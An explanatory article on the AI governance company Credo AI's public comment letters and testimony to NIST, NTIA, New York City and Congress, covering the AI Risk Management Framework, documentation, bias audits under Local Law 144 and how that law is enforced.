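# Credo AI's public policy engagement: comment letters and the US AI Safety Institute Consortium

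## Credo AI, the authorities it wrote to, and how a comment letter works

Credo AI is an American company that sells software for AI governance, meaning the rules, records and checks an organisation uses to control the AI systems it builds or buys. Navrina Singh founded it in 2020 and is its chief executive. Since 2021 the company has also told US public authorities how it thinks organisations should document, test and oversee AI, mostly through comment letters, which are written responses to an authority's published request for views. Most of its known letters went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that writes voluntary standards and guidance.

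### The company and its product

In a letter to NIST, Credo AI (2021) described itself as a startup that had worked with more than 120 organisations over the previous 18 months, including large companies, nonprofits and regulators, to gather insights about governing AI. That wording covers research conversations as well as sales, so the figure is not a count of customers.

The product is built around what the company calls Policy Packs. Credo AI (2022) told New York City officials that it converts regulations, standards and industry practice into these packs, and that customers use them to assess their models, datasets and development processes. On its website, Credo AI describes the packs as checklists of actionable steps. For example, if a law required employers to test a hiring tool for unequal outcomes, a pack for that law would split the duty into tasks such as running the test, attaching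 the result and recording who approved the tool for use.

Credo AI's platform has grown to cover more rules and offer more features. *Written Statement of Navrina Singh* (Singh, 2023), a submission to a Senate forum, said the platform helped customers follow the European Union's AI Act, NIST's guidance and the work of the international standards bodies ISO and IEEE, among others. By August 2025, according to *America's AI Action Plan* (Singh and Ray, 2025), the company also offered advisory staff, controls on AI bought from outside vendors, and an inventory of a customer's models, datasets and AI agents.

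This gives Credo AI a commercial interest in the subject of its letters. In June 2024 it commented on NIST's draft Generative AI Profile, a guide to managing the risks of systems that produce text, images and other content. *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Risk Management Framework GenAI Profile* (Gamboa, 2024), the blog post announcing the comment, also said that the draft was already built into the company's platform and invited readers to get in touch. A firm that sells tools for following guidance gains when the guidance is detailed and widely used. It also sees where organisations struggle to apply the guidance, and Credo AI gives this experience as its reason for writing.

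Singh has had a second channel to the federal government through the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the president. The Commerce Department appointed her to the committee in April 2022, and Credo AI's website still listed her as a member in July 2024.

### What NIST and NTIA could do

NIST could not impose AI rules on companies. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2021, Congress directed it to develop "a voluntary risk management framework" for trustworthy AI, according to *NIST Seeks Feedback on Draft AI Risk Management Framework*, a note from the law firm Wiley. NIST published the resulting AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in January 2023, and companies were not legally required to follow it.

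The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is another Commerce Department agency with no power to make AI rules for companies. It advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. In 2023 it opened an inquiry into audits and other checks on AI with its *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment*, and it closed the inquiry with a report of recommendations in March 2024.

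A successful letter to NIST could therefore change a text that companies were free to ignore, and one to NTIA could change the advice that the government received. Voluntary guidance can still become binding later if a legislature writes it into a statute or a large customer writes it into a contract. Credo AI's marketing appeals to the interest of customers, with Gamboa promising that users of the platform could demonstrate compliance with the AI RMF to customers and the market. That promise is somewhat at odds with the government's own description of the framework. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) quotes a joint roadmap of December 2022 in which American and European officials called the AI RMF "not a compliance mechanism" and warned against using it as a stand-alone checklist. A Credo AI customer can show a buyer which of NIST's suggestions it has followed,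 but not that it has met a legal requirement, because the framework contains none.

Other recipients of Credo AI's views had stronger powers. When the company wrote to New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection in 2022, the department was preparing penalties under a city law on automated hiring tools. The senators who received Singh's 2023 statement could propose and vote on legislation.

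### One request from start to finish

NIST's work on the AI RMF shows what happens to a comment letter. On 29 July 2021 the agency published a request for information (RFI), an official invitation to comment, in the Federal Register (2021), the government's daily journal. NIST listed eight attributes it thought the framework should have, such as plain language and common definitions, and 12 topics on which it wanted views. Respondents could address any of the topics or raise others, and could file through a government website or by email. NIST warned them to leave out confidential business information because it would publish relevant comments unedited.

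NIST extended the original deadline of 19 August to 15 September. Its formal notice of the extension, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), states that those who had already commented did not need to do so again.

Credo AI dated its letter 15 September, the last day for comments. The company answered three of the 12 topics: the greatest challenges in managing AI risk, existing standards and tools, and how far the framework should deal with governance. It asked NIST to give weight to record-keeping and the human decisions behind an AI system as well as technical measurements. Singh signed the letter with a data scientist, the head of product and Alan Davidson, an adviser on technology policy.

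NIST considered the answers as a group. It prepared a brief summary of them before a public workshop on 19–21 October 2021, according to *AI RMF Development* (2021), the agency's running timeline of the project. An agency that makes binding rules must respond to the significant comments it receives, but an agency that issues an RFI for voluntary guidance has no such duty. Respondents who wanted to know what happened to a suggestion had to look for it in the next document.

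The next document was a concept paper of 13 December 2021, which NIST (2021) said incorporated the RFI responses and the workshop. The agency took comments on the paper until 25 January 2022 and released a first full draft on 17 March. It held a second workshop at the end of that month, with one of the three days on harmful bias, and promised to work feedback received by 29 April into a second draft. That draft came out in about August 2022. FedScoop's *NIST releases expanded artificial intelligence risk management framework draft* reported that NIST had clarified the outcomes it wanted organisations to reach, added a section on the framework's intended audience and explained how the risks of AI differ from those of ordinary software. A third workshop followed in October, and NIST published version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, 18 months after the original notice.

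By then NIST had received about 400 sets of formal comments from more than 240 organisations, including Credo AI. The figure covers the successive drafts, so it is not the number of answers to the 2021 RFI. The organisations came from industry, universities, civil society and government, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Unveils AI Risk Management Framework 1.0*.

An agency's questions also matter when judging whether a comment letter shaped the result. In July 2021, NIST asked, as its twelfth topic, how far the framework should cover governance issues, including the make-up of development teams. Credo AI said that it should cover them, and the finished framework has a part devoted to governance, but NIST was already considering the idea before the company wrote.

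### The four functions of the AI RMF

The finished framework has two parts. In the first, NIST explains how to think about AI risk and lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system: it should be valid and reliable, safe, secure and resilient, accountable and transparent, explainable and interpretable, protective of privacy, and fair, with harmful bias managed. In the second, NIST sorts the work of managing risk into four functions:

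- **Govern**: the organisation sets its policies for AI, assigns responsibility for each system and trains its staff to take the risks seriously.
- **Map**: it works out what a particular system is for, who will use it and whom it may affect, and identifies the risks that follow.
- **Measure**: it tests and monitors the system to find out how large those risks are.
- **Manage**: it decides which risks to deal with first, acts on them and plans for what to do when something goes wrong.

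Governing is part of the other three functions, since someone has to decide who does the mapping and who reads the test results. NIST also publishes a Playbook of suggested actions for organisations that want more detail, and it is closer in form to a Policy Pack than the framework is.

### Documentation, audit and assurance

Much of what Credo AI asked for depends on a few terms that people often confuse. To illustrate the differences, suppose a software vendor sells a tool that scores job applications, and a hospital uses it to shortlist nurses.

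Documentation is the written record of the tool. The vendor might produce a model card, which describes the tool's purpose, test results and known limits, and a dataset card, which explains where the training data came from. The hospital might write an impact assessment of how the tool could harm applicants. Credo AI calls such documents governance artifacts. An audit trail is a record of the decisions, data and tests behind the tool from conception to use. It would include, for instance, who chose to train the tool on ten years of past hires and who approved the current version.

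An audit checks the tool, or how an organisation manages it, against stated criteria. The criterion might be the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment practice that each group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. Say 200 men and 200 women apply, and the tool shortlists 60 of the men (30%) and 42 of the women (21%). The women's rate is 70% of the men's, so the tool falls short of the rule. An auditor could also examine the hospital's procedures, for example by checking whether a recruiter ever looks at the applications that the tool ranks lowest.

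Assurance is the broadest of these terms. NTIA uses it for audits, assessments, certifications and other mechanisms that give people grounds to trust a system. NTIA says assurance should let outsiders judge whether claims about a system are true, whether the system meets baseline criteria for trustworthy AI, or both. If the vendor advertises that its scores predict job performance equally well for older and younger nurses, assurance gives the hospital evidence to support that claim.

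A model card that reports the 70% ratio is complete as documentation even if the tool is bad, but it doesn't help the women who missed the shortlist until somebody acts on it. NTIA likewise treats disclosure as an input to accountability, one that depends on regulators, courts or customers using it.

Checks also differ by who carries them out:

| Type of check | Who carries it out | In the hiring example |
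|---|---|---|
| First-party | The organisation responsible for the system or its use | The vendor tests its own tool, or the hospital reviews its own use of it |
| Second-party | A customer, or someone acting for the customer | The hospital examines the vendor's tool before buying it |
| Third-party | A body independent of both builder and user | An outside audit firm with no stake in the tool tests it |

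Credo AI's software mainly serves vendors, who can use it to keep their own records, and buyers, who can use it to question their suppliers. An independent auditor may later draw on those records, but a company's use of software to assess itself is not third-party assurance, however thorough the records are.

### The known submissions

Three of Credo AI's known submissions survive in full on government websites: the 2021 letter to NIST, the 2022 letter to New York City and Singh's statement to the Senate forum. Another three appear in the government record only as entries in lists of commenters. In December 2023 NIST (2023) asked for information to help it carry out President Biden's executive order on AI, including ideas for a generative AI companion to the AI RMF, and NIST lists a comment from Credo AI. The following spring NIST (2024) sought comments on four draft documents. Credo AI appears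 in NIST's list for the Generative AI Profile and NIST's list for a plan to promote AI standards internationally. The company summarised its comment on the Profile in the blog post already mentioned and its comment on the plan in Gamboa (2024), *Credo AI's Comments on NIST's Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards*.

| Date | Recipient | Subject | Text found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 September 2021 | NIST | RFI on the planned AI RMF | Full letter |
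| 6 June 2022 | New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | Penalties under the city's law on automated hiring tools | Full letter |
| 29 November 2023 | US Senate AI Insight Forum | Transparency, explainability, intellectual property and copyright | Full statement |
| 2 February 2024 | NIST | RFI on its tasks under the executive order on AI | Official listing only; full text not found |
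| 2 June 2024 | NIST | Draft Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1) | Official listing and company summary; full text not found |
| 2 June 2024 | NIST | Draft plan for global engagement on AI standards (NIST AI 100-5) | Official listing and company summary; full text not found |

The Senate statement is a different kind of document from the others because Singh wrote it for a discussion the organisers had invited her to. She had also testified before a House science subcommittee in 2022.

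Credo AI may have filed a later comment on the White House's AI Action Plan. The government invited comments on the plan early in 2025, and NITRD, the federal office that helped run the request, reports 10,068 responses. In August 2025 Singh and Ray wrote that they saw "our recommendations" reflected in the plan, but they cited no document.

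## What Credo AI asked for on documentation and disclosure

In September 2021 Credo AI asked NIST to recommend that companies keep better records of how they build AI. By November 2023 Singh was asking the Senate to require companies by law to publish such records. Over the same period the company came to want a federal AI regulator and a grace period for companies still learning to comply.

### The 2021 letter to NIST

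Credo AI told NIST that the most pressing problems in managing AI risk lay in the processes and incentives around development. It ranked the divide between disciplines first. Compliance officers, auditors and ethicists cannot easily express their concerns in a form developers can act on, and developers report metrics that the others struggle to interpret. If an insurer's compliance officer asks for a pricing model that treats customers fairly, the data scientist still needs to know which statistic to compute and what result would be acceptable.

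Credo AI was also worried that policy might not keep up with the technology. Rules broad enough to last for years may be too vague to change how anyone builds AI, and precise rules may soon be out of date, so the company thought governments would have to revise their policies as AI changed. It saw bad incentives too, since developers gain from racing for performance, and companies that guard their intellectual property prevent outsiders from verifying their claims.

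Nobody could evaluate the risk of an AI system comprehensively, in part because companies recorded too little about how they had built it. Credo AI's remedy was the audit trail, which it called "the foundational building block of an accurate understanding of AI risk". It wanted companies to record who was on the team, where the data came from and which evaluation standards the team had committed to beforehand. Committing in advance makes it harder to run several tests and report only the one the system passed. If a system later does harm, investigators can search the trail for decisions that contributed.

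A trail for a single system shows what the team decided, but not which decision caused a bad result. To find that out, researchers would need comparable trails from many systems and data on how each system performed in use. Credo AI claimed only that full trails would "begin" to supply the necessary data, and it gave no example of a trail that had explained a failure.

### The five human factors and the AI RMF

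Credo AI also asked NIST to include requirements on five "human" considerations in AI development. The finished AI RMF covers all five to some extent, but as voluntary outcomes rather than requirements. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), a cross-reference between the framework and another set of controls, counts 72 items in the framework's four functions. The table lists the items that most closely match the five considerations.

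| Factor | What Credo AI wanted | Closest items in AI RMF 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Use case | Attention to the human and business reasons for applying AI to a problem | Map 1.1: document the intended purpose, setting and applicable laws. Manage 1.1: decide whether to go ahead |
| Data | Questions about the human decisions on what data to use and how | Map 2.3: document how the team collected and selected data, including whether the data are representative |
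| Evaluation criteria | Business, compliance and technical staff agreeing on metrics and required levels | Measure 1.1: choose metrics for the most significant risks and document what the team cannot measure |
| Team diversity | Companies considering the diversity of their teams when judging the risk of bias | Govern 3.1: have a diverse team inform decisions about risk. Map 1.2: reflect demographic diversity among those who establish the context |
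| Individual accountability | A standard for holding individuals and organisations accountable for decisions | Govern 2.1: document roles and responsibilities. Govern 2.3: have executives take responsibility for decisions about risk |

NIST's text matches Credo AI's requests most closely on use cases and diversity. On evaluation criteria, Credo AI had wanted NIST to address power inside organisations, for instance when a sales director gets a pass mark lowered over an analyst's objections, but NIST's item on metrics does not. The gap is wider on accountability. Credo AI had argued that people have no incentive to make good decisions unless someone holds them to account for the outcomes, but a company can name a responsible executive, as NIST suggests, and still impose no consequences when a decision turns out badly.

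NIST may remove the passages on diversity. According to a notice in the online edition of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), the White House told the agency in the July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. On an ordinary reading, that includes the wording on demographic diversity in Govern 3.1 and Map 1.2. NIST could still keep the advice to draw on people from different disciplines, and the instruction does not affect the other four factors.

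The revision is unfinished, according to NIST's project page, *AI Risk Management Framework*, so the 2023 wording stands for now. But the plan that Singh and Ray saw as reflecting Credo AI's recommendations also threatens one of the company's earliest requests.

### From voluntary records to mandatory disclosure

A year after the letter, Singh (2022) urged Congress to make companies report on how they buy, develop and use AI, in *Prepared Testimony of Navrina Singh*, given to a House science subcommittee on 29 September. She explained that there were no clear benchmarks for whether a system was fair or transparent, so many companies kept their test results to themselves because they could not tell how the figures would compare with a competitor's. If companies had to report, policymakers could compare approaches, develop benchmarks and eventually write enforceable standards.

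This plan needs comparable figures, but Singh insisted that no single measure of fairness suits every use. In her example, a credit model should find different groups creditworthy at roughly similar rates, while a cancer-detection system should be equally accurate for each group. A regulator could compare two lenders on their approval rates but not rank a lender against a hospital. It would need a separate benchmark for each kind of use, so Singh asked for context-specific rules.

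Credo AI already supported mandatory disclosure when Singh wrote to the Senate forum in November 2023. She now applied that position to the whole generative AI supply chain. She wanted governance artifacts from companies that train foundation models (large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that others build products on), firms that provide infrastructure, and firms that sell finished applications. She imagined a report card for every AI system, with figures for its performance, robustness and fairness and an evaluation of its risks.

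She called it "valuable to consider" requiring private companies to provide governance artifacts, but "essential to mandate" disclosure reports on responsible AI. Those reports would cover a company's evaluations of its systems, the steps it takes to govern them before and after deployment, and the percentage of investment that goes to AI safety and governance.

The percentage was a new idea, and Singh did not define it. A company that spends $20 million on safety and governance could report 10% if it divides by an AI development budget of $200 million, or 1% if it divides by total investment of $2 billion. It would also have to decide whether an engineer who fixes security flaws counts as safety staff. Congress could settle these questions with accounting rules, but the figure would still measure effort, and a company with a high percentage could release a badly tested system.

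Singh also asked for money for the Commerce Department so that NTIA and NIST could develop a common taxonomy of AI risks. Companies could then describe the possible impacts of their systems consistently, which would make their disclosures easier to compare.

### Sandboxes and a federal AI body

The Senate statement included two further proposals that were not in the House testimony. One was to create "AI assurance sandboxes", controlled settings in which companies would test their transparency and risk-reduction measures and get feedback from regulators. Companies in a sandbox would have a grace period to adapt to new rules before risking penalties. Singh argued that mistakes are inevitable in a young field and that companies try harder to comply when mistakes don't cost them money. For instance, a regulator might tell the maker of a medical chatbot that its model card leaves out error rates,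 and the company could then correct the card without paying a fine.

Singh did not say how long the grace period would last, who could enter a sandbox or whether a company could sell its system in the meantime. The grace period only delays some paperwork if the chatbot runs on test cases, but if patients are already using it, they suffer from its mistakes while the company avoids the penalty. She also did not discuss compensation for people harmed during that time, which a legislator would have to settle before adopting the idea.

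The other proposal was for an independent federal agency or a Cabinet-level post for AI. Singh agreed that existing agencies needed more staff, money and expertise to oversee AI in their own fields, but doubted they could provide all the safeguards needed, especially for generative AI. The new body would oversee research investment, coordinate a national strategy and have the power to regulate AI, including foundation models.

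This was a marked change from 2021, when Credo AI had told NIST that governments were "appropriately wary of regulating too quickly". The design also has a weakness, since a body that both promotes and regulates a technology may go easy on the industry it is trying to build up. That complaint led Congress to split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Singh expected a single body with enforcement powers to speed up safety standards, but she did not say how she would keep promotion and regulation apart. An independent agency is also quite different from a Cabinet post, because a president can normally dismiss a Cabinet member at will.

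### The 2024 comments to NIST

Credo AI's next submissions again concerned NIST's voluntary guidance. NIST lists the company's February 2024 response on the executive order, and Credo AI commented on the draft Generative AI Profile in June. The June comments aimed to make the guidance easier to use, according to Gamboa's summary. Credo AI proposed dividing the risks into model risks and output risks, to match how companies develop products. For instance, personal data memorised by a model might count as a model risk, and a false answer to a customer as an output risk. The company also wanted NIST to illustrate each risk with specific scenarios and to let users filter the suggested actions by their type of model.

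Credo AI also asked NIST to break the actions into achievable steps and define the evidence that each required. For example, a team could split testing a chatbot for false answers into choosing the questions, running them, recording the error rate and having a named person review the result. The evidence would be the test log and the reviewer's decision. With that level of detail, a manager can assign the tasks and see which are done.

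NIST released the final Profile on 26 July 2024. It lists 12 risks and more than 200 actions, according to another contributor's summary, *NIST: Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) and AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF)*. NIST kept a single list of risks rather than adopting the division into model and output risks. In a footnote, it suggested that organisations might group the risks into malfunctions of the model, misuse by people and harm to society. It labelled each action with the risks it addresses, which partly met Credo AI's wish to connect the two. But it did not specify what evidence would show that an organisation had carried out an action, so companies and their software suppliers still have to work that out.

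### What a lender would need from its supplier

Suppose a bank licenses a general-purpose language model to read the payslips and bank statements that loan applicants upload. The model extracts each applicant's monthly income, which the bank's own scoring system uses to recommend a decision. The bank depends on the supplier for part of the documentation because it did not train the model. The bank has to write the rest because the supplier does not know how the bank will use the model or who its applicants are.

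| Subject | From the supplier | Added by the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Model card with the intended uses, version and known limits | The exact task, and the decisions that the model may not make |
| Data | Dataset card with the sources, dates and known gaps of the training data | A record of the applicant data it uses and how staff prepared them |
| Performance | Test results and an account of the method | Tests on its own applications, with separate results for different groups |
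| Risks | Report on known failures and the supplier's safeguards | Impact assessment for applicants, and arrangements for human review and appeals |
| Changes | Notice of each new version and what is different | New tests, and the name of the person who approved the update |

The bank's own tests are the most important step. Suppose the model card lists an accuracy of 97%, and the bank gets the same figure when it tests the model on 10,000 past applications. The model misread the income of 80 of the 8,000 salaried applicants (1%) and 220 of the 2,000 self-employed applicants (11%). The model card is correct, but the model is 11 times as likely to misread a self-employed applicant's income. The supplier could not have reported this because it had never seen the bank's applications.

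The bank must then check the lending decisions themselves. In her House testimony, Singh described an automated system that gave a woman a much lower credit limit than her husband, although they had the same address and joint income. A test of how well a model reads payslips would not reveal such a gap. The bank would have to compare approval rates and credit limits for men and women, and record which measure of fairness it chose and why.

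The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the US, similarly starts from a clearly defined and documented purpose in its framework for examining how banks use AI, which it now calls "super intelligence" (OCC, 2026). The framework's 16 components include vendor risk, testing, and documentation and auditability. The OCC also advises examiners to look at consequences more than technical sophistication, so a simple program that can start payments may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts. In the example, the bank would need a fuller record if the model's figure could lead to a refusal that no employee had reviewed.

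NIST has since begun to standardise part of the supplier's share of documentation. In July 2026 it published a first draft of guidance and templates for public-facing AI documentation, according to *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), a notice from ANSI, which coordinates American standards. NIST took comments until 16 September and plans to pass the finished draft to a standards organisation.

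The templates would help the bank compare suppliers, but they cover only datasets and models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital rights nonprofit, objected that they leave out whole systems, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. CDT argued that many of the most significant risks come from how components interact. At the bank, for example, a misread payslip causes harm only when the scoring system acts on it.

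### Whether disclosure makes AI safer

The bank could complete every document in the table, report the 11% error rate, and still launch the system unchanged, so disclosure helps only if someone acts on it. Singh told the senators that assessment and reporting encourage responsible practices and that Credo AI had seen this first-hand, but she gave no figures. In 2022 she had cited research by *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group, which found that leaders in responsible AI were nearly three times as likely as other companies to see business benefits from it. That research looked at the business results of whole programmes, so it cannot show that publishing documents reduces harm.

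Credo AI had an especially direct commercial interest in disclosure rules. Singh had told the House that customers could use its tools to generate model cards, assessment reports and transparency reports automatically. A year later she suggested that the Senate consider requiring companies to provide documents of this kind. In the same statement she called the company's own "AI Trust Reports" critical for generative AI startups. The proposed spending percentage could also help sales, because a company could probably raise its published figure by buying governance software. As early as 2021, Credo AI told NIST that the market lacked tools for bringing technical and non-technical staff together, and that standards could help close this gap, which its own product was meant to fill.

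The company's best reply is that buyers cannot judge their suppliers without documentation. Fuelle, Eisenberg and Gamboa (2024) pointed out in *Credo AI Joins New NIST AI Safety Institute Consortium* that most enterprises build their applications on AI systems from other companies. This makes it harder to choose a product and to evaluate the finished application, and they wrote that reporting by suppliers makes both easier. The bank's case supports them, because without a model card the bank would not know which uses the supplier had tested or when a new version had replaced the one it approved.

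Organisations that do not sell governance software have made much the same case. In comments to NIST that February, CDT (2024) called documentation a prerequisite for managing risk and holding companies accountable, because records help an organisation keep track of its systems, identify the riskier ones and prepare for outside audits. Credo AI's commercial interest is therefore a poor reason to reject disclosure rules altogether, but a better reason to look closely at details such as how many documents a rule demands and whether a small firm could produce them without buying special software.

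A buyer also needs reason to trust the documents. *Response to RFI Related to NIST’s Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024), by the nonprofit research institute Data & Society, repeated the House science committee's warning that methods for testing AI safety are contested and lack scientific validity. A supplier can honestly report the result of a test that poorly predicts how the model will behave in a bank, and it can also leave out a bad result. Credo AI acknowledged part of this problem in 2021, when it wrote that trade secrecy limits people's ability to verify claims about AI systems, and that other forms of oversight depend on such verification.

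## What Credo AI said about audits and independent assurance

Credo AI set out its views on audits most fully in June 2022, in a letter to New York City about a law on hiring software. It wanted the city to define the audits the law required and to make them test more than how many people from each group a tool selected. The city's final rules supplied most of the missing definitions but kept the narrow test. The company raised audits again with NTIA in 2023 and asked NIST for an auditing standard in 2024.

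### New York City's law on hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that scores, classifies or recommends people for hiring or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the employer has put a summary of the results on its website. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool on them. Fines are up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

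In spring 2022 the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, invited comments on a schedule of fines. Credo AI (2022) objected that the law did not define "bias audit" beyond requiring an assessment of disparate impact (unequal outcomes between groups) by sex, race and ethnicity. It did not discuss the amounts of the fines.

DCWP published draft audit rules that September, revised them in December and adopted a final version in April 2023. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023, according to CIO Dive. The table compares Credo AI's points with the final rules.

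| Credo AI's point | The city's final rules |
|---|---|
| The law does not define a bias audit | The auditor must at least calculate each group's selection rate and its impact ratio (the group's rate divided by the highest group's rate), by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of these |
| Someone outside the vendor and the employer should write the audit criteria | The city set the minimum calculations, and the auditor may add others |
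| "Independent auditor" is unclear | The auditor may not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and may not work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either |
| Checking outcome ratios alone is too simple | The ratios are the only test the city requires |
| Audits should also cover disability, age and sexual orientation | Not adopted |
| Auditors need the model, the demographic data and the outcomes | Auditors must use data from real use of the tool if there are enough. Nobody has to give them the model |
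| Published summaries should help people understand how a tool works and for which groups it works better | Employers must publish the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios for each group |

Credo AI had asked whether a company could audit its own tool, and whether a Big Four accounting firm would have to separate its auditing from its consulting. The city's first draft, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2022), barred only people involved in using or developing the tool from auditing it. Mike Fetzer commented that a vendor could therefore have one team build a tool and another audit it. The final rules prohibit this. They also bar a firm that helped build the tool from auditing it, but do not say whether selling the employer unrelated consulting, such as tax advice, would disqualify a firm.

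DCWP credited public comments in general for the tighter definition. Credo AI had raised the question before there was a draft, and Fetzer then raised it about the draft's wording, so it is hard to credit the change to either.

The request to add disability, age and sexual orientation was a matter for the City Council, which had written the mandatory categories into the law. Credo AI noted that the Council's first public draft of the bill had covered more groups. The categories that remained are the ones employers already report to the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), so the figures are easier to get. A single ratio would also be a poor measure of bias against disabled applicants. Software that rates recorded interviews might mark down people with speech impairments but not wheelchair users, and an average across all disabled applicants could hide the problem.

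Even data on sex and race can be hard to obtain. One vendor told DCWP that most vendors lacked this data and that employers often chose not to share it. The final rules let an auditor pool records from several employers, or use test data if there are too few real records and the summary explains why. But without access to the model, an auditor who finds that a tool favours men might still not know which details in the applications cause this.

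### What the four-fifths test misses

Credo AI feared that auditors would only apply the four-fifths rule. Under that rule, a tool that selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women fails because the women's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75, which is below 0.8.

New York City requires the employer to publish this ratio but sets no minimum. The employer can post 0.75 on its website and keep using the tool, although a rejected applicant might cite the figure in a discrimination case. In one of the rules' worked examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". Three of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives the women a ratio of 0.33, and the rules would still allow the employer to use the tool.

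A perfect ratio can also be misleading. In the following example, each group has 100 applicants, 30 of them qualified, and the tool selects 30 people from each group.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selected | 30 | 30 |
| Qualified and selected | 27 | 15 |
| Qualified but rejected | 3 | 15 |
| Unqualified but selected | 3 | 15 |

The selection rates are equal, so the impact ratio is 1.0. But a qualified applicant has a 90% chance of selection in group A and only a 50% chance in group B, where the tool selects unqualified applicants in place of the qualified ones it misses.

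An auditor who compared only the qualified applicants would find a ratio of 50 ÷ 90, or about 0.56. But it is hard to know who was qualified, because employers can check job performance only for the people they hired. If the auditor relies on recruiters' opinions instead, the comparison will reflect any bias the recruiters have.

Other commenters on the city's draft found further problems. Fred Oswald of Rice University showed that the rule depends heavily on how selective the employer is. Selection rates of 1.5% and 2% fail the rule although they are half a percentage point apart, while rates of 76% and 95% pass with a gap of 19 points. Liz O'Sullivan, of the audit company Parity, warned that results for different jobs can cancel out when combined. For example, a tool might select 50 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men for nursing jobs, but 10 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men for engineering jobs.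 The combined ratio is 1.0 because the tool selected 60 of 200 people of each sex, even though the women's ratio in engineering is 0.33.

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 study of the law, makes a similar point. It uses the term "disparate impact audit" rather than the law's term, "bias audit", because the audits measure only one type of bias, and only by race and gender.

But Credo AI went too far when it wrote that such simple checks would "add no value to the protection of candidates". The women in the first example would probably never have learned of the 0.75 ratio if the law had not required the employer to publish it. The ratio is a reasonable first check because it takes little effort to calculate and needs no judgement about who deserved the job. Credo AI was right, however, that an employer should not treat a good ratio as proof that its tool is fair.

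### Enforcement of the law

Many employers have published no audit. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, researchers checked 267 employers and found 14 audit reports and 12 notices to candidates. Most of the published audits showed ratios above the EEOC's threshold. The researchers suspected employers were posting favourable audits and withholding the others, since publishing evidence of discrimination could invite lawsuits that cost more than the city's fines.

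An employer without a published audit may still be complying with the law. The final rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a software score 30% of the weight and an interview 40% needs no audit. Outsiders usually cannot see these weights, so they cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is exempt or is ignoring the law.

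New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli audited DCWP's enforcement and reported in December 2025 that it was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). His auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, where DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 instances had not been proved, but the difference suggests that DCWP was missing most of what a closer look would find.

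DCWP had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post an audit, according to the comptroller's summary, republished by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). This is a serious weakness in a system that relies on complaints, because applicants who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain. The comptroller also criticised how the department handled complaints. He made 13 recommendations, and DCWP promised to adopt most of them, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

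Credo AI's 2022 letter would not have prevented these problems. It focused on the quality of audits and did not discuss how the city would find employers that had never commissioned an audit, even though DCWP had asked for comments on penalties.

### NTIA's inquiry into AI accountability

In April 2023 NTIA asked the public 34 questions about AI assurance. It received roughly 1,447 written comments (NTIA, 2023). According to the *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), which closed the inquiry, about 1,250 came from individuals and 175 from organisations, nearly half of which were in industry.

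Ellen Goodman, the report's principal author, described accountability as a chain. Companies first provide information about their systems through documentation, disclosure and access. Evaluators use this information to audit and test the systems, and regulators, courts and customers then impose consequences on companies whose systems fall short. In New York City, this process often failed at the first step because employers published nothing.

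The report recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations of high-risk AI systems as needed, using their existing powers or new ones. For some systems, this would mean an evaluation before release and more afterwards. Goodman also listed what an audit should examine:

- whether the system does what the company claims
- whether the remaining risks are acceptable
- whether the data are good enough
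- whether the company has adequate controls
- whether it has told the people affected enough about the system

New York City's bias audit covers only part of this list. The audit the report describes is closer to what Credo AI had wanted from the city.

Credo AI's comment in the inquiry is a seventh known submission, in addition to the six listed earlier. Goodman cites it in at least seven notes, including one that supports her point that underdeveloped standards leave companies unsure how to comply and make audits less useful. The company also asked for a taxonomy of AI risks and for special disclosures to the government about foundation models. It had already proposed the assurance sandbox and the federal AI body that Singh would recommend to the Senate that November.

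Credo AI wanted some of the disclosures to go to regulators and to companies building on a model, but "not the general public". In New York it had wanted audit summaries that ordinary candidates could understand. The two positions are compatible, because candidates mostly need an audit's results, while developers need technical details of the model. But limiting access would make it harder to check a company's claims for journalists and academics, who have no contract with the supplier entitling them to ask for more.

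Goodman also named Credo AI, along with the audit firms O'Neil Risk Consulting & Algorithmic Auditing and Eticas, as examples of auditors already using methods for measuring AI systems. Credo AI had asked New York City to settle a question about the independence of the Big Four. The same question would apply to Credo AI if it evaluated a system for a client that also paid for its governance software.

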